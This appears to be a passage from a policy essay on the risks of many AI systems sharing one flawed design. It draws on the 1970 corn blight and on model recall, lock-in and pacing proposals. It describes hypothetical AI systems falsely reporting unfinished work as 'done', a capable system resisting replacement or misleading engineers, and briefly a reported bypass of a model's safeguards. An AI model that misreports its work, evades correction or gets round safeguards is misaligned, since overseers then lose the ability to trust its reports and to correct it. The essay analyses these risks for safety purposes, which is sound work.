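American farmers had a similar problem with a shared component in 1970. Hybrid corn seed comes from crossing two inbred lines, so the seed-bearing plants must not pollinate themselves. Seed companies used to pay workers to remove the pollen-producing tassels by hand. From the early 1960s, many companies avoided this expense by breeding plants with *Texas male-sterile cytoplasm*, an inherited trait that stops the plants from producing pollen.

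Bauer, in *The Corn Blight Problem*, estimates that 85 to 90 per cent of the corn grown in 1970 had the trait. The trait made plants unusually vulnerable to a new strain of the fungus that causes southern corn leaf blight, which had until then been a minor disease in the United States. Nobody knew about this weakness when breeders adopted the trait. Bruns (2017), in *Southern Corn Leaf Blight*, reports that scientists discovered the strain in the Philippines in 1961 and that it reached the American Corn Belt in 1969.

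In 1970 the blight spread from the south-eastern states to Minnesota and Ontario. The harvest was about 700 million bushels below the forecast of 4.8 billion, a loss of roughly 15 per cent, though drought caused part of it. Bruns puts the cost at 1 billion dollars. A later reassessment, *Reconsidering the Lessons Learned from the 1970 Southern Corn Leaf Blight Epidemic*, estimates the loss at 16 per cent of the crop, worth about 8 billion dollars today.

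Most of the inbred lines used to produce hybrid corn in 1970 had the same trait, although the crop looked varied. According to AgWeb's *When the Corn Died*, the plant scientist Art Hooker wrote that spring that companies were using many different inbred lines, which gave the hybrids genetic variety. Open models can also look more varied than they are if a thousand products with different names and uses all run variants of one set of weights.

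Two scientists in Wisconsin had already exposed the weakness with a simple experiment. They planted inbred lines that were genetically identical except that some had the trait and others did not. Only the lines with the trait were susceptible, according to University of Wisconsin–Madison's *History No. 2 Yellow Leaf Blight of Corn csm T Visual* (2025). AI developers could use the same method by testing pairs of models that differ in just one component.

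Bauer says the epidemic needed a vulnerable crop, a virulent fungus and warm, damp weather, and that removing any one of these would have prevented it. The trait could therefore be used for years without causing a disaster, but those years gave no evidence of how the crop would fare against a strain that hadn't yet arrived. A widely used AI system may likewise work well until attackers find a weakness or circumstances change. Attackers, like the fungus, gain most from a weakness that many targets share.

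*Reconsidering the Lessons Learned* describes the epidemic as an unlucky consequence of a useful technology, rather than a catastrophic mistake by breeders, as is commonly thought. The trait saved labour every year, while the epidemic lasted only one year. A monoculture can be worth its risks if people can recover from the worst loss, but recovery is much less certain in the more serious versions of the AI scenario.

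### What uniformity has in its favour

Uniformity also made the blight easier to fix. The American Phytopathological Society says that plant scientists had identified the cause and a potential solution by late summer 1970, while the disease was still spreading. Two years later, after one cycle of seed production, the solution was in place and average yields were 10 per cent higher than ever before. One discovery about one trait applied to nearly the whole crop, whereas unrelated weaknesses would each have required a separate discovery. One repair to a shared AI design could likewise serve all its users, although replacing the design has its own difficulties.

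People can also test a single design more thoroughly. If a design has a flaw that appears in one in 10,000 tasks, 30,000 test tasks have a 95 per cent chance of revealing it. If testers divide those tasks equally among ten designs, each with a different flaw of this kind, the chance of finding any particular flaw falls to 26 per cent. When the ten designs are equally popular, on average 74 per cent of users will have a system with an undiscovered flaw, compared with 5 per cent if everyone uses one design.

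The ten designs don't reduce the chance that every user is affected. Testers still have a 5 per cent chance of missing all ten flaws, because they run the same number of tests in total. Variety still helps because the ten flaws would probably cause failures at different times. This calculation assumes a fixed amount of testing. If each new design comes from a company that pays for its own 30,000 tests, testers will miss only 5 per cent of the flaws, whether there is one design or ten.

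A shared design also passes on its strengths, as Askin and colleagues' safe teacher models did, so a well-built original could improve the systems derived from it. Small firms that fine-tune a carefully tested model may get safer systems than they could have built themselves.

### When variety helps

The hospital is safe as long as one of its five systems works, but in other situations a single failure is dangerous. Suppose five companies each run an AI system that controls part of an electricity grid, and a mistake by any one system can black out the country. The table compares the two situations, again assuming that each system fails in 1 per cent of cases.

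| How the failures are related | All five fail (hospital) | At least one fails (grid) |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | Once in 10 billion | Once in 20 |
| A fifth have a shared cause | Once in 500 | Once in 24 |
| Identical | Once in 100 | Once in 100 |

Variety makes the hospital much safer and the grid about five times as dangerous. Yudkowsky's argument about aggressive AIs resembles the grid example, because a hundred independent designs give a hundred chances that one will be aggressive. Variety therefore protects better against the ordinary mistakes of many limited systems than against one system powerful enough to do irreparable harm alone.

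The hospital benefits from variety only if its systems are of similar quality and somebody acts when they disagree. Chen had groups of three models vote on answers. On a hard set of questions, the groups did 10 percentage points worse on average than their best member, because weaker models outvoted it. When Chen matched the models for accuracy, a varied group did 2.7 points better than a vote among three answers from the best model. Chen found this modest gain clearly in only one of the settings tested.

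A firm that uses the office system would get little protection from a checker fine-tuned from the same open model, and would have another design to test. A separately pretrained checker should do better, provided it is about as accurate. The best way to catch a payroll falsely marked "done" is to compare the entry with the bank's record of payments, because that record doesn't depend on what any language model has learned.

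## Whether a flawed design in wide use can be corrected

Checking the payroll against the bank's records protects one firm's employees, but the system that made the false entry stays in use, and so do its copies. Whether the flaw can be removed depends on who can change those systems. The maker of a closed model can change it for every user at once, but after a developer publishes a model's weights, everyone who runs a copy has to replace it separately. Later models trained on the flawed model's outputs need their own fixes. A sufficiently capable system might prevent anyone from changing it.

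### A model that only its maker runs

A company that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw it by sending users' requests to another model. To repair it, the company can return to an earlier version, add a filter or retrain the model, which usually takes the longest. The main obstacle to withdrawal is that customers like the model or depend on it.

OpenAI met this obstacle when it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, at the launch of GPT-5. Many users missed GPT-4o's warmth and complained, and within days OpenAI restored the model for paying subscribers. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026.

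OpenAI could have switched GPT-4o off at any time, so the delay came from its reluctance to upset customers rather than the time a withdrawal takes. It was also only replacing an old product, and would probably have been firmer if the model had been putting lives at risk. But the users were defending the manner that had attracted them to the model. Customers who chose the office system because it works without asking permission would likewise resist losing it, at least until they learned about the false entries.

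In June 2026 Anthropic withdrew a new model from all users in less than a day. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had released the model in two forms on 9 June. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer and was for a small group of trusted computer security partners. Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that led it to identify weaknesses in software and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. After learning of this, the US government imposed export controls on 12 June that barred foreign nationals from using either form. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it suspended both forms for everyone.

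Anthropic responded with an improved *classifier*, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. It stops the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time, but it also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after the suspension.

Lawrence (2026) reports in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that a senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in dealing with the problem. Anthropic replied that weaker models could find the same weaknesses. One of these models was Kimi K2.7, from a Chinese series of open-weight models that no government could have withdrawn in this way. Cody (2026) argues in *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* that the government could not easily keep the restriction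 in place while comparable abilities were available elsewhere.

The episode shows that a government can take a closed model off the market worldwide in a day, and that a company can block one known behaviour in less than three weeks. It is much weaker evidence that a design people have used for years can be recalled. Fable 5 had been available for only three days, so few customers could have come to rely on it. Anthropic also had a report describing the technique, so it didn't have to trace an unexplained fault to its cause. A classifier couldn't recognise and block a false "done" entry, because it looks the same as a true one.

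Customers usually get more warning. Google Cloud, which also offers Fable 5, lists the model's retirement date as no sooner than 8 June 2027, a year after the launch. A hospital could use that year to test a replacement, but it could do little about a same-day withdrawal and couldn't easily predict one. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the government's new arrangements a de facto licensing system. The government had not published the framework by October, and outsiders did not know which models it covered.

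### A model with public weights

Nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release, as Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out in *Beyond the Binary*. The developer can delete the file from Hugging Face and publish a corrected one, but existing copies keep working, and the developer usually doesn't know who has them. For those copies to be corrected, each operator has to hear about the flaw, take it seriously and install the new version.

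Variants take more work to correct. A firm that fine-tuned the flawed model has to repeat the fine-tuning on the corrected weights and test the result. If it used LoRA and kept the adapter as a separate file, it can try attaching the adapter to the corrected weights. This takes less work than repeating the fine-tuning, but the adapter was trained to fit the old weights, so the firm still has to test the combination.

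Suppose 10,000 systems have the flaw and operators replace 10 per cent of the remaining flawed systems each month. If nobody makes new copies, the number falls below 100 after 44 months. If people who haven't heard about the flaw then add 5 per cent to the number left each month, it takes 82 months. If they add more than about 11 per cent, the number grows despite the replacements.

Slowing the supply of new copies can help even if nobody can reach the old ones. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that controls can still work after developers lose control of the weights, but only at the right chokepoints. For an accidental flaw, the obvious chokepoint is the download site. Since 200 models account for about half of Hugging Face's downloads, replacing a few files could protect many future users.

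Public weights also make some repairs easier. If the original developer goes bankrupt or denies the flaw, a university or a rival can correct the weights and publish the result. Customers of a closed model depend on its developer to correct it.

### Successors that have already learned from it

Withdrawing a flawed model does not correct successors that have already trained on its outputs. The easiest fix is a written instruction, like the one OpenAI used to stop GPT-5.5 from mentioning goblins, but it leaves the tendency in the weights.

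A more thorough repair is to train the successor against the unwanted behaviour. The developer can also return to a version saved before the model learned from the affected data and repeat the later training. This may be affordable if the data entered late in post-training, but if it entered early in pretraining, the developer has to pay to repeat almost all of the training.

A developer who knows about a flaw may still be unable to filter it out of the data. Forethought describes experiments in which a teacher model's answers expressed a liking for some target, and a student model picked it up even though other models had filtered the answers. This happened even when the researchers told the filtering models what the target was. Retraining the student with a safe teacher may work better, as it did in Askin and colleagues' experiments.

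A rival that secretly distilled the model may be the hardest to reach, because the maker doesn't know to warn it and the rival can't ask which outputs were affected without revealing the distillation.

### Systems that could resist replacement

In these three cases, people can still replace the flawed system if they are willing to bear the cost. A much more capable AI might be able to stop them. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any person. It argues that AGI would make it feasible to keep an institution faithful to almost any chosen goals for millions of years, and plausibly trillions, but it does not claim that this is likely.

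Past regimes fell for reasons that might no longer apply. Leaders aged and died, foreign armies invaded, and soldiers and officials changed sides. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years. AI systems do not age, and an institution that replaced its soldiers and officials with AI would have no human staff who could desert it.

The argument has three steps:

1. *The institution preserves its goals exactly.* It can store an entire AI mind that understands the goals and can apply them to new situations. It keeps many copies in different places and regularly corrects any that differ from the majority. If each copy of a digit has a 1 per cent chance of an error between checks, the majority of three copies is wrong about once in 3,400 checks, and the majority of five about once in 100,000.
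2. *AI systems pursue those goals faithfully.* This assumes that people can eventually solve the *alignment problem*, the problem of making an AI pursue the goals its designers intend.
3. *Nobody can overthrow the institution.* This assumes that it starts with unchallenged military and economic power, for example because most of the world's major powers agreed to create it. It could then watch everyone else closely enough to stop them from building a rival.

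Finnveden and colleagues consider the first and third steps solid and the second less certain. An AI that acts in a changing world has to keep learning, and what it learns might change its goals. People's values seem to be spread across many habits and intuitions. If an AI's values are similarly spread out, new experiences could shift them even if the stored copy stayed unchanged.

The proposed safeguard is to restart the stored original whenever an important decision comes up. The institution could brief several copies in different ways and let them discuss the question or vote on it. Finnveden and colleagues say that voting removes drift that is effectively random. But systems with the same weights tend to share weaknesses, so an unfamiliar situation could mislead most of the copies in the same way.

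The institution could avoid unfamiliar situations by halting philosophy and even technological progress. Finnveden and colleagues think this would make it fairly easy to stay stable on Earth for millions of years. But if it stopped progress too early, it might be unable to leave Earth before the expanding Sun ended life there in a few billion years.

Error correction that preserves an AI system's stored goals would also preserve any mistakes in them, which is worrying if the design is flawed. People who had solved the alignment problem would probably make fewer such mistakes. If people keep building more capable AI without solving it, Finnveden and colleagues expect that misaligned systems could end up in charge permanently. The goals of those systems might keep changing, but people still couldn't correct them.

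### When a defect becomes irreversible

Some harm is irreversible from the start. If a system falsely marks a hospital order "done" and a patient dies as a result, replacing the system can't undo the death. The design itself becomes irreversible only when no one who wants to replace it can.

A design can be reversible even when removing it would be very disruptive. If a hospital still employs clerks who can process orders by hand, it can switch off its AI system and endure a difficult week. If the last of those clerks left ten years ago, switching it off might kill more patients than the flaw does, so the managers may reasonably keep a system they know is faulty. They can still replace it once somebody builds and tests an alternative.

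Correction is much less certain when it depends on the flawed system. Suppose the software firm uses its own office system to distribute the repair and record which customers have installed it. Some installations fail in the uncommon way that triggers the flaw, but the system marks them as done, so the firm believes the repair is complete. An engineer can still discover the mistake by inspecting customers' computers. But a more capable system with harmful goals might control access to those computers or mislead the engineer about what was on them.

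There may be no single moment when this happens. Finnveden and colleagues note that an institution could first make itself stable for a few decades, then use that time to extend its stability to centuries. Dependence on an AI system could grow in the same way, with each step looking reversible when people take it. Some stability is desirable, and Finnveden and colleagues suggest that an institution could resist every source of change except a few that people endorse, such as democratic votes or moral reflection.

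### Preparing for repairs

Forethought recommends that AI companies build "transition infrastructure", which means preparing for changes in AI behaviour before they are needed. A company could draft alternative rules and consult the people who would have to approve them. It could also prepare the training examples and tests, train a smaller model for internal use, and try the new behaviour with a limited group of customers. These preparations shorten the time between finding a flaw and removing it, but they don't help the company find the flaw sooner.

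A company can prepare in this way only for changes it can imagine. Nobody could have made training examples to correct the false "done" entries before discovering them. Still, a company that had practised one change would probably make another more quickly.

One of Forethought's own examples, preparing to make models less *corrigible* (less willing to accept correction from people), could make later repairs harder. Forethought suggests it because the best future may need AIs that pursue what is good more independently, but acknowledges that this view is disputed. If a company made a model less corrigible and the model turned out to have a flaw, the company might struggle both to fix the flaw and to make the model corrigible again.

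Forethought also advises companies to watch for "wet cement" moments, when AI gains a new use and nobody has settled how it should behave. For example, companies have no stable standard for how an AI agent should treat people other than its user. A Claude model running a vending machine might give far too generous a deal to a customer who asks nicely, or it might drive a very hard bargain. An early choice could become the industry custom. The advice addresses premise 2, since it aims to improve a design before others copy it. Forethought recommends traits that would be good in almost any future, such as honesty and impartiality, but admits that these are hard to find.

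Better records of which models a system descends from would help investigators find a flaw's cause and identify who needs a warning. These records would have to include the parent that supplied the weights and every model whose outputs entered the training data. If each link has a 90 per cent chance of being recorded, the record of a five-link chain will be complete only 59 per cent of the time. Companies could require records from their suppliers, but a developer that secretly distilled a rival's model would have good reason to leave it out.

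### A wait before the next generation

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI companies should slow the growth of their models' abilities so that work on preventing risks could keep up. His sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), proposed legislation that includes a waiting period. A company that trains a frontier model significantly more capable than earlier ones would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future frontier models. A government agency could later make the wait much longer.

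Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. Amodei said the wait could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

The proposal addresses premise 4 by slowing the spread of a flaw to successors. If a company produces a generation every 90 days and takes 240 days to trace a flaw, about 2.7 generations pass before it finds the cause. If the wait adds its full length to the time between generations, that number falls to 2.3 with a 14-day wait, 1.6 with 60 days and 1.3 with 90 days.

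Some recent problems took more than 90 days to find or explain. OpenAI took about four months to find the cause of the goblins after first measuring them, and Anthropic took about seven months to find the fourth break-in by one of its models. But the problem with Fable 5's safeguards became known within three days of release, and OpenAI found GPT-6.1 Astra's faults in testing before release. A wait of 60 to 90 days therefore seems long enough to catch flaws that testers or outsiders notice quickly, but not ones that show few symptoms.

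The extra time helps only if someone uses it to look for flaws, for example by searching the company's records or letting staff try the model on ordinary work.

The wait would also do little about copies and variants. Customers could use a new model from the day of its release, and firms could keep fine-tuning open models too weak to count as frontier models. The rule might never apply to the office system in the scenario.

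Some critics consider the proposal far too weak. In *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, even if it applied to every small improvement from January 2027. Anthropic's 14-day wait would delay it by about two weeks. Both estimates are medians from a model with wide uncertainty. Lifland supports waiting periods but wants longer ones, and thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development and probably an agreement with China.

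In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) calculates that if six generations remain before AI escapes human control, waiting 14 days at each one adds 84 days in total. He thinks Anthropic should stop building such systems, whatever its competitors do. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

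David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, objects from the opposite side. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that he calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation to serve its own interests. He argues that large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of compliance, but the many small custom models that businesses use could not support them. For example, a 5 million dollar assessment would take 0.01 per cent of the annual revenue of a company that earns 50 billion dollars, but half the revenue of a company that earns 10 million.

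The strength of this objection depends on which models the law covers. Amodei's proposed wait is for frontier models with significantly greater abilities, so it would neither burden most small custom models nor protect against their faults. Extending the rules to them would make Sacks's objection much stronger. But VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models, especially ones that people can download and alter until few safeguards remain. A fault like the office system's is also likely to arise in small custom models.

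*Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks would rely on product liability instead of government approval. Amodei wants regulation as well as liability, and Mowshowitz agrees in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that liability alone isn't enough.

The threat of lawsuits gives every developer a reason to test, including small firms the frontier rules don't cover, and it doesn't require a regulator to know in advance what to look for. But victims can't sue before learning what caused the harm. In the office scenario, they learn this only after an engineer finds the flaw, and by then the damages may be more than the software firm can pay.
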